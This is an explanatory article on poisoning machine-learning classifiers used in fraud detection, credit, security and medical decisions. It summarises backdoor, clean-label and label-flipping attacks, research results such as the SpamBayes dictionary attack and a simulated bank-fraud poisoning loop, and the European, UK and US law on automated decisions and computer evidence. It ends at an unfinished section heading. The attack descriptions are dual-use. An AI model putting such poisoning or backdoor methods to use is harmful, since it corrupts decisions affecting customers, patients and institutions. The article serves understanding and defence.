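# Poisoned classifiers in fraud, credit, security and medical decisions

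## What is a poisoned classifier?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns cases to categories, such as a card payment to "fraud" or "not fraud", a scan to "clear" or "suspicious", or a loan applicant to "likely to repay" or "likely to default". A poisoned classifier is one that somebody has deliberately corrupted, by tampering with its training data or the model itself, so that it makes the errors they want. Research on such attacks began in 2006 in computer security, with spam filters and worm detectors, and has since spread to image recognition, medicine and finance. The subject matters outside computer science because banks, insurers, hospitals and security services treat a classifier's output as fact and act on it, for example by blocking an account, refusing a claim or stopping a traveller.

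### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. To build a fraud model, a bank gathers past payments, each with its features (the amount, the hour, the merchant) and a label giving the known outcome. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn features into an output, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers hold back some labelled cases and check how many the model gets right. Nobody writes a rule for what fraud looks like. The model learns that only from the labelled examples, so anyone who can change them can change what it classifies as fraud.

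The output is usually a score. The bank picks a threshold, say 0.8, and flags every payment that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. A false positive is an innocent or healthy case that the model wrongly flags, and a false negative is a guilty or ill case that it fails to flag. The table below uses invented numbers for 10,000 payments.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
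|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

This model is right 97.8% of the time. A model that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, because only 1% of payments are fraudulent. About seven in ten of the payments the first model flags are legitimate.

An anomaly detector doesn't need labels of this kind. It learns from cases that its owner presumes to be normal, builds a description of them (in the simplest designs, an average case and a permitted distance from it) and flags whatever falls too far outside. It can catch a type of fraud nobody has seen before, but it also flags cases that are merely unusual, such as a pensioner buying a motorbike. An attacker has no labels to falsify, so they must get malicious activity into the "normal" data. A taxonomy of attacks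 on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because machinery ages. An intruder who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining can make a later attack look normal.

### Aims and methods

Some poisoners want to make a model so unreliable that its owner switches it off or stops trusting it. NIST classes this as an "availability" attack. Others want to cause errors only on chosen cases, such as one company's invoices or one person's face, without affecting the rest. NIST also describes attacks on a subpopulation, meaning every case that shares certain features. These attacks require little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned examples they need is proportional to the size of the group.

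A backdoor is more flexible than a targeted attack, which commits the attacker to particular victims at training time. To plant a backdoor, the attacker teaches the model a hidden rule that produces a chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in an input. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case, in which a yellow sticker made a traffic-sign classifier read stop signs as speed limits. The attacker can choose victims after training, but must influence both the training data and the input that carries the trigger.

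Poisoning methods differ in whether the attacker mislabels the training examples. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses "dirty-label" for attacks that give examples the wrong label. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker crafts the content of the examples, and every label is correct. Cinà and colleagues describe one technique that adds faint noise to a picture of a parrot until the model's internal representation of it matches that of a particular dog. A reviewer sees a correctly labeled parrot, but after training on the picture, the model classifies the dog as a parrot. Clean-label attacks suit an attacker who can submit data but can't control its labels, though they generally need more poisoned examples than dirty-label attacks.

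An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reran a published attack of this kind, changing 1,500 labels (3%) in a set of 50,000 small photographs. The model then assigned 99.7% of the test images that carried the trigger, a faint wave pattern, to the attacker's category, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. Dey and Islam could not reproduce the original result for a different trigger, a small patch in the corner. They got 32.4% success, whereas the original work had reported 99.9%.

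All of this is data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker instead alters the model's parameters directly or corrupts a ready-made component that someone else will build on.

### Evasion, honest error and drift

A fraudster who splits a large transfer into small ones to stay under a model's threshold is practising evasion, which changes the input but leaves the model unchanged. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check with masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs, mostly to claim unemployment benefit. The evidence of evasion is in what the person submitted, whereas the evidence of poisoning is in the training data or the model file, which may be months old. Poisoning also makes every decision since the last training run suspect.

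Bad data is not necessarily poisoned, since clerks mislabel records and old records go stale. A July 2026 legal article on Mondaq, written for Nigerian technology companies, reserves the word "poisoning" for deliberate manipulation because the investigation, legal analysis and remedy all differ from those for an honest error. An honest error needs correcting, but deliberate manipulation also raises the questions of who did it, what else that person touched, and whether the organisation is itself a victim of a crime.

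Drift is harder to distinguish from poisoning. It happens when the world changes and the training data no longer matches it. Prices rise, shoppers go online, fraudsters change their habits, and the model gets worse though nobody has interfered with it. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, calls it "crucial to distinguish" drift from poisoning. It offers the rule of thumb that gradual change points to drift, while abrupt and dramatic change points to an attacker.

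An investigator should not rely heavily on that rule, because a patient attacker can feed poison in slowly, and a good backdoor produces no visible change until someone uses it. Automatic drift alarms are not conclusive either. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned several models that learn continuously from network traffic and counted how often a standard detector raised an alarm. For one simple model, it raised 13 alarms with no poison, 13 with 40% of the labels falsified, and 10 with all of them falsified. For another, the counts were 0, 15 and 10. The study is modest and used extreme doses, but it does not support the idea that an alarm means an attack or that the absence of one means the model is safe.

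Delays in learning the true outcome also make the investigator's job harder. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that a bank learns whether a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer complains, and that in clinical prediction the wait can take years. Until then, staff can monitor only the inputs and the scores. When Solozobov simulated drift in a public set of about 590,000 transactions, this monitoring caught every case in which the payments themselves changed but missed those in which the payments looked the same and only their relation to fraud had changed.

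Mistaking poisoning for drift can make the problem worse, because the usual response to drift is to retrain on the latest data, which may also be poisoned. Tracing an attack back to the responsible examples, which researchers call poison forensics, depends on what the organisation has kept. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for finding a malicious participant in shared training typically assume a stored record of the training process. Without that record, or at least a copy of the data as it stood on the day of training, investigators may have little to examine.

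### How poison gets in

The most accessible way to poison a classifier is through ordinary use, which requires no break-in. Fraud models and spam filters need regular retraining to keep up, and the new examples come from the people the model is supposed to judge. A fraudster who controls both ends of a payment can decline to report it, and the payment may enter the next training set as legitimate.

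Attackers can also poison a classifier through its labels. Fraud analysts, claims handlers and radiologists create labels in the course of their work, and many organisations pay contractors or online crowd workers to create them. Dey and Islam add a less obvious source, the "teacher" model, whose outputs serve as labels for a new model. In every case, someone other than the model's owner decides what counts as the right answer.

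Training data can also come from outside the organization, either bought from brokers or collected from the web. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what it serves. According to the NSA guidance, enough control over a dataset to poison it effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many instances and $60 in some. Those figures are for huge collections of images and text, not credit files. They matter to a bank or hospital mainly because of the general-purpose models that other companies train on such collections.

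That makes the model itself an entry point. Few organisations train everything from scratch. They license a finished product, download a pre-trained model and adapt it, or send their data to a contractor with more computing power. Cinà and colleagues observe that a dishonest trainer has every reason to keep ordinary accuracy high, because the customer will check it before accepting delivery. (Why that check misses backdoors is also for later.)

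Several banks or hospitals may also train one model together without pooling their records, which is called federated learning. Each partner trains on its own data and sends only parameter updates to a central server, which combines them. The server never sees the data behind an update, so a single compromised partner can send a malicious update. According to NIST, an attacker usually has to control a large share of the partners to wreck the joint model. Compromised partners can also insert a backdoor through their updates, but it tends to fade if they stop taking part regularly.

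Insiders do not need any of these routes, because an employee with write access to the training data, the code or the stored model can change it directly. The NSA guidance therefore advises organisations to protect data against their own staff from the moment it arrives.

### From a spam filter in 2008 to backdoors in 2026

One of the earliest clear demonstrations of poisoning through ordinary use came in 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam compared with legitimate mail. It then combines the scores of the most indicative words in a message and uses two thresholds to classify the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, say every week,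 on the mail it receives, and that the attacker can only send it email.

The attack used spam that contained an entire English dictionary. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a supplier's name occurs in five of the legitimate ones and in no spam. The filter treats the name as a sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that mention it, the name occurs in about 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as a strong sign of spam. The dictionary messages did this to tens of thousands of words at once. When they made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter.

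The researchers qualify the 1% figure by noting that the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

A narrower version of the attack targeted a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam full of words that the bid was likely to contain. With 300 such messages against a mailbox of 5,000, and only 30% of the bid's words guessed correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the target messages. Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that tests each new message for harm before training on it. It caught every dictionary message but could not identify the narrow attack, because that attack harms a message that has not yet arrived. Both attacks would now be called clean-label, because the attack messages were correctly labelled as spam in training.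 Both caused false positives, which harmed honest senders.

Backdoors came later, and a 2026 experiment sets them beside plain label flipping under equal conditions. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three standard kinds of classifier on 8,000 small images, once with handwritten digits and once with items of clothing, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples. For label flipping they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. For the backdoor they stamped a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of an image and relabelled it as category 0. They then measured clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images the model got right, and the attack success rate, the share of images with the square that went to category 0. These are the results for digits at 20% poisoning:

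| Model | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

Flipped labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by seven points, which a competent team would notice, while the backdoor lowered it by only a fraction of a point. Across both image sets and all three doses, the backdoor worked at least 96.7% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.3 points. The random forest was the most accurate model and withstood wrong labels best, but it learned the backdoor perfectly on the digits even at the 5% dose. Accuracy and resistance to random mistakes therefore did not predict security in this experiment. However, the experiment was small and used simple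 models and a trigger that anyone could see, and 5% is a lot of training data for an attacker to poison.

Much smaller doses can work. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested two models of a new type that use a table of labelled examples each time they make a prediction. The data were records of network traffic, which are closer in form to a bank's data than pictures are. Ten poisoned rows in a table of 2,000 were enough for malicious traffic with the trigger to pass as harmless in 96% to 100% of cases. The trigger was deliberately obvious, with feature values far outside the normal range, and a simple range check might well have caught it. In another test, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the table, with preference given to those closest to the opposite category. Accuracy did not systematically fall,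 even when a fifth of the table was chosen this way.

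## Which regulated decisions rely on classifiers, and when does an output count as fact in law?

Before a classifier's number can become a fact with legal consequences, somebody chooses a threshold, and a program or an employee acts on the result. The legal harm a poisoned model can do depends on how many of these steps its output passes through before anyone questions it.

### From data to decision in four sectors

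A bank's fraud model scores a payment in a fraction of a second, using the amount, the payee, the device and the customer's history. If the score is above a set threshold, the bank declines or holds the payment. Since October 2024, UK rules have let a bank hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. For money-laundering alerts, an analyst reviews the alert and may pass it to the bank's reporting officer, who can file a suspicious activity report, a confidential notice to the authorities. A UK bank that asks the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed with a suspect transaction may wait seven working days for an answer. A refusal starts a further 31-day freeze, which a court can extend. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime, so the bank may freeze the account without giving a reason. Benefit agencies use similar models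 to pick claims for review, and an official then decides whether to withdraw the benefit or reclaim past payments.

Sources differ on how often a person intervenes. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes models as "primary decision engines" whose outputs trigger blocked transactions and credit approvals with little opportunity for human oversight. A 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Both accounts can be right because the regulators counted uses rather than decisions, so an autonomous fraud model counts as one use however many payments it screens in a day.

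In consumer lending, classifiers mostly use data on past repayments, current debts and income. Lenders usually refuse applicants who score below a cut-off, and often use the score to set the credit limit and interest rate for those above it. A corrupted model can therefore harm someone whose application succeeds. If it moves a borrower from a 6% band to a 9% band, a five-year loan of £10,000 costs about £855 more in interest. Because the offer looks ordinary, the borrower has little reason to complain.

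Security models have a wider range of consequences. An employer's anomaly detector learns when staff usually log in and what they download, and an alert can start an investigation that ends in dismissal. A face-recognition system compares a passer-by with a watch-list and, if the similarity score is high enough, alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025.

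In a 2022 judgment on airline passenger records (C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out self-learning systems for assessing travellers against risk criteria and required staff to review every match individually. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviews found that the automated checks had wrongly flagged at least five out of every six people they identified.

Diagnostic software usually leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. It scores a scan, compares the score with the manufacturer's threshold, and marks a suspicious area or moves the scan up the radiologist's queue. The doctor's diagnosis then determines treatment and may support a certificate of fitness to work or drive. In July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The list covers authorised products and does not show how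 many hospitals use them.

Health insurers also use models to predict how much care a patient needs, and a prediction can lead an insurer to refuse payment. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state regulators, reported in May 2025 that 84% of the 93 health insurers it surveyed used AI in some form. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity.

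| Sector | What the model scores | Immediate result | Possible legal consequence | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Payments, accounts, benefit claims | Hold, alert or review | Frozen money, report to the authorities, benefit withdrawn | 33% of UK financial firms used AI to detect fraud (Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024) |
| Credit | Likelihood of repayment | Refusal, or a place in a price band | No contract, or one on worse terms | About half of some 400 Swiss financial institutions used AI or were developing it, for any purpose (Swiss regulator FINMA, 2025) |
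| Security | Staff behaviour, faces, travellers | Alert to an investigator or officer | Dismissal, search, arrest, refusal of entry | 37% of UK financial firms used AI for cybersecurity (Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024) |
| Medicine | Scans, symptoms, expected need for care | Mark on a scan, place in a queue, coverage recommendation | Treatment given or withheld, certificate issued, insurance claim refused | More than 1,200 authorised devices (FDA, 2025); 84% of surveyed US health insurers (NAIC, 2025) |

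### How a probability becomes a finding

Many fraud models only rank cases, so a score of 0.8 means that a case is more suspicious than one scoring 0.7, not that it has an 80% chance of being fraud. Developers can calibrate a model, which means adjusting it until about 80% of the cases that score 0.8 are fraudulent. Even then, the score describes a group of similar cases and does not establish what a particular customer did.

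The threshold then hides the remaining uncertainty. Payments that score 0.81 and 0.99 are both "flagged", and the case file may record only the flag. An employee who writes "suspected fraud" beside it turns a statistical estimate into a statement about a person, and the next reader may not know that a model was involved.

Whether that statement is good enough depends on the legal standard. In English criminal law, suspicion requires only a possibility that is more than fanciful, as the Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006). A civil court must find something more likely than not, and a criminal court must be sure of guilt. In the first section's invented example, only 29% of the flagged payments were fraudulent, so a flag from that model could justify suspicion but could not by itself support a civil finding of fraud or a conviction. The danger is that an organisation will close an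 account or withdraw a benefit because of a flag that was only good enough for an alert.

False negatives are harder to notice, and although the law has procedures for challenging a finding, it has few for detecting a missed one. If a poisoned model passes a fraudulent payment or a diseased scan, there is often no decision letter, no case file and nobody with a reason to appeal.

### When a score is itself a decision

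European data protection law has the most developed test for automated findings of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their health, reliability or finances.

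A legal effect changes a person's rights or legal status. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 give the examples of a cancelled contract, a refused housing benefit and a denial of entry to a country. A similarly significant effect leaves legal rights intact but seriously alters someone's circumstances or choices, for example by preventing them from getting credit or using a health service. A long account freeze could well meet one of these tests, while a routine request for a second password would normally meet neither.

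Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The second exception may help fraud teams, because the regulation's preamble names the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise. A separate EU directive covers police work and contains a similar restriction.

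Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* how the Court of Justice, in December 2023, undermined many companies' belief that they could avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the last step. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

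The Court applied three conditions, all of which must hold:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a score.
- Automated processing alone must produce it. SCHUFA's score met this condition because a computer generated it from personal data.
- It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

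The Court treated the score as an automated decision in itself because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, a score counts as a decision only if the lender draws "strongly" on it, but the judges did not say what share of refusals must follow low scores to meet that test. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* emphasises how much the German court still had to decide, including whether the score had in fact determined this refusal. That court also had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, which it doubted because the relevant statute regulates the use of scores, not their creation.

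Contract terms may not protect a credit reference agency either. Agencies commonly require customers to treat a score as only one factor, and some require a human to make the final decision. According to Pinsent Masons' *GDPR ruling has commercial implications for credit reference agencies*, such clauses may fail if the outcome always follows the score. The law firm considers the obvious remedies unattractive because customers would resist audits of their decisions, and adding a human reviewer at the agency would threaten the agency's business model. In February 2025, the Court applied the same approach to Dun & Bradstreet, whose credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract.

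Noguera expects the reasoning to spread to health, insurance, housing and employment. It also applies to a fraud-scoring vendor whose client banks freeze nearly every account its model flags. An attacker who poisons that model corrupts the decision itself at all of those banks at once, and the employees who approve the freezes add little protection.

### What reform has changed

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Article 22 generally prohibited significant decisions made wholly by automated means, with some exceptions. The new articles let organisations make such decisions on any ordinary lawful basis except a new one for certain "recognised" interests, provided they offer safeguards that include a way to obtain human review. The stricter approach survives mainly for sensitive data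 such as health records.

The new law treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so an employee who routinely approves whatever the model recommends should not count as meaningfully involved. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment, but it does not bind them, because the Court of Justice delivered it after Britain had left the EU's legal system. British law is therefore less settled than EU law on whether an upstream score is itself a decision.

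The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in its "Digital Omnibus" package of November 2025. The text would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. This would make automated lending easier to justify, but it would not reverse SCHUFA, because it does not change the meaning of "decision". The proposal will have no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

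### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts start by presuming that a computer was operating correctly when it produced the evidence before them. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a public call for evidence, traces the history of this presumption. From 1984, a party relying on a computer document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing that requirement. Since 2000, a party challenging computer evidence has had to produce some evidence that the computer may have malfunctioned. If they do, the party relying on the computer evidence must prove that the computer was working.

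The presumption saves time in cases that nobody seriously disputes, but it works better for visible breakdowns than for hidden errors, as the Post Office Horizon convictions showed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested on the Law Commission's mistaken view that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by bad data entry.

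A poisoned classifier fits that assumption especially badly. The computer may be operating correctly in the narrow sense that its hardware and program run exactly as designed, while the learned parameters contain an attacker's rule. A defendant would have to find evidence of tampering in a model that the prosecution or a private company controls.

Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 may also help. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. The section plainly covers a figure that a clerk typed in, but it is less clear whether it covers a training label that an analyst attached to somebody else's payment years earlier.

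Parliament considered abolishing the presumption in 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), which reproduces the official record of 10 March, she withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to address the problem through court rules. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot relayed the minister's comparison with other countries: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal testing of systems, and India has a statutory authentication process. He observed that criminal courts in those countries continued to function.

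Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer's evidence "without having proper access to the system", according to Parallel Parliament. For a poisoned model, this is the most important difficulty. Court rules can require a party to disclose more, but disclosure helps only if the organisation has kept the model and its training data.

The bill became law that spring without the amendment. On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes criminal court rules, approved draft rule amendments on computer output so that ministers could consult interested peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that its main worry was the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The draft dealt with how parties comply with existing evidence law, including section 129, and did not abolish the presumption. Court rules govern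 procedure, so removing the presumption outright would probably take another Act or a ruling from a senior court.

The Ministry of Justice has indicated that reform should cover fraud classifiers if Parliament returns to the issue. Its call for evidence listed automated fraud detection software among the systems to include, and it excluded photographs, text messages and breathalyser readings.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

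US federal courts have no general equivalent of the English presumption. When an expert relies on a model's output, the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and asks whether the expert used enough data and a reliable method. But if no expert testifies, Rule 702 does not clearly apply. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face-recognition match presented by a witness who only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The opponent cannot cross-examine the software and may learn little from the witness.

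Rule 901(b)(9) already lets a party authenticate machine output by describing the process and showing that it gives an accurate result. Authentication establishes only that the output came from the system, but the dispute is usually over whether the system was right. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, in the *Texas Law Review*, covers this confusion between authenticity and accuracy and examines what courts would lose if the rule disappeared.

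The proposed Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's reliability test to machine output that a party offers without an expert. The first version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied to all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commenters thought that was too broad. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association supported action, saying that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others thought the problem was too rare to need a rule. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be required.

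Judge Furman's committee revised the text in May 2026. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. It would require advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and what records it keeps.

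For poisoning, the records and outside access are the most useful items on that list. If a model can't be explained, the note also lets a party rely on validation studies that show a low error rate. But a backdoored classifier can pass such a study because it behaves normally on ordinary cases. The draft concentrates on non-malicious problems, such as bias and use outside a system's intended purpose, and does not specifically address whether anyone could have altered the model or its training data.

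Rule 707 was not in force in late 2026, so judges still had to rely on the existing rules. The committee that supervises all federal court rules sent the proposed rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gives 15 October as the date for a conference with technical experts and practitioners. The questions for that meeting included whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, which means mid-2029 at the earliest.

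### Flags that outlive the model

Most automated findings pass between organisations and never reach a court. In Britain, banks, insurers and phone companies share fraud records through Cifas, a not-for-profit body whose members filed more than 421,000 cases in 2024. A record of suspected fraud by a customer can stay on its database for six years. Cifas expects members to have evidence that goes well beyond a model's alert. It also expects them to make their own enquiries before they turn somebody down, but this protects people only if each member does it.

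Suppose a bank's poisoned model flags an honest customer in January 2026, and a hurried analyst files a fraud record in March. The bank discovers the tampering in April and withdraws the model, but the record can remain until March 2032. Before then, a second bank may see the record and close the customer's account, and a lender may treat the closure as a further sign of risk. Each organisation then has its own entry, and none of the later entries mentions the original model.

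The flag can also affect other models. Zeng and colleagues warn that financial systems continuously reuse model outputs as future inputs. If the second bank trains its next fraud model on confirmed cases from the shared database, the false record becomes a training label. Deleting the original entry does not remove what the new model has learned from it.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To comply after a poisoning attack, a bank would have to know which fraud flags came from the corrupted version of its model and where it sent them. A record that holds only a name, a date and the words "suspected fraud" lacks this information.

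On the day of the SCHUFA scoring judgment, the Court of Justice also ruled on the agency's practice of keeping information about discharged debts for three years, although Germany's public insolvency register deleted it after six months. According to MediaLaws, the ruling means that a credit agency may not keep such data longer than the public register does. This limit depends on the register having a fixed deletion date. A fraud flag has no such public source, and withdrawing the model that produced it does not cause it to be deleted.

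## What can poisoning do to fraud and credit models?

Undetected frauds, like false fraud records, put wrong labels in a bank's training data. The bank stores these frauds as legitimate payments and retrains its model on them, for example every two weeks. The new model learns that such payments are normal, which moves the boundary between fraud and legitimate payments slightly in the thief's favour. A somewhat larger fraud may then pass and enter the next training set.

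The bank, not the thief, wrongly labels each successful fraudulent payment as legitimate. The payment evades the current model and also poisons the next one, which is trained on that label.

### A simulated theft from thirty customers

In 2023, Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated this loop in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, using records from an Italian bank. They had about 584,000 legitimate transfers from 2012 and 2013, 471,000 legitimate transfers from 2014 and 2015, and a file of 627 transfers that included real frauds. The real frauds were too few to train on, so they generated artificial ones until fraud made up about 1% of each set. At most 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds in the later set were real.

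The simulated bank trained six kinds of fraud model on the later set. The attacker used the earlier set to build a stand-in for the bank's model and tested each planned fraud on it first. The team varied how much the attacker knew. An attacker with full knowledge had an exact copy of the bank's model as the stand-in. One with partial knowledge knew which features the model used and when the bank retrained it. One with no knowledge of the model had only some of the victims' past payments.

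In every version, the attacker had already compromised thirty customers, for example with malware, and could watch their payments and send new ones in their names. The frauds began close to each victim's normal habits and grew over two months. If the model flagged one, the bank put that victim's account on hold and the attacker could take nothing more from it.

An attacker with full knowledge escaped detection and took between €213,000 and €1.03 million, depending on the model and on how quickly the amounts rose. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attack for 55% to 91% of the victims (the detailed results go as low as 53%). The average total stolen still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, or about €12,900 per victim at the highest, because the attacker kept taking growing sums from the remaining victims.

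The bank's choice of model affected how much the attacker stole more than the attacker's partial knowledge of the system did. Using the same strategy and no knowledge of the model, the attacker took €349,876 from a bank with a support vector machine and €65,107 from one with a random forest. Learning the features and the retraining schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

The poisoning rates that Paladini and colleagues report imply that, when the attacker lacked full knowledge, an average of only 55 to 114 frauds per run entered a set of about 476,000 payments, so it is unclear how much of the theft depended on retraining. The bank's models gave recent payments extra weight, which increases the effect of recent poison. But they also compared each payment with the customer's own history, such as the total spent in the past 14 days. A fraud that goes undetected joins that history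 at once, so the customer starts to look like a bigger spender before any retraining.

The team generally found no substantial difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining, and did not test the attack on a model that never retrained. The experiment shows that a patient thief can exploit the system as a whole, but not how much of the loss came from the poisoned model.

The simulation also assumes that the bank learns of a fraud only when its model flags it. Real customers who lost thousands of euros would probably complain within two months, and each complaint would stop the theft and correct a label. The totals are therefore a better estimate of what the models alone would let through than of what a bank would lose.

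### A defence and its cost

Removing outliers is a common way to clean training data, but the frauds in this attack resemble the victim's ordinary payments. Paladini and colleagues tried two outlier filters and a standard defence from image recognition, and none helped consistently.

Their own defence trains the model on imitation attacks. At each retraining, the bank picks genuine payments at random and keeps the amount and time but changes details such as the recipient and the internet connection. It labels these altered payments as fraud, and each one that the current model would have accepted replaces its original in the training data. This trains the new model not to accept a payment just because its amount and time are plausible.

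The table shows the average theft by the attacker who raised the amounts fastest, against a bank that retrained every two weeks. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many small decision trees.

| Bank's model | No knowledge | No knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
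| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |

Across all the attacker's strategies, the defence cut thefts by 18% to 84% when the attacker had full knowledge. When the attacker knew less, the defence sometimes stopped the attack completely, but in one test of the random forest with an anomaly detector, thefts rose by 32%. The defence works mainly by blocking the first attempt. For the support vector machine in the table, it reduced the total stolen by an ignorant attacker by 91%, but the remaining thefts grew almost twice as fast from week to week.

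The defence increased the number of legitimate payments wrongly flagged as fraud by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. Even without the defence, about 79% to 88% of the payments the models flagged were legitimate, because the team had tuned them to catch more than 90% of frauds. If a bank wrongly flagged 5% of a million legitimate payments, the defence would add between 6,700 and 41,000 false alarms.

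The test also favours the defence in some respects. The same researchers designed both the attack and the defence, and they assumed that the bank starts with clean data and knows roughly how such attackers behave. They recommend further tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Could fraudsters do this to a real bank?

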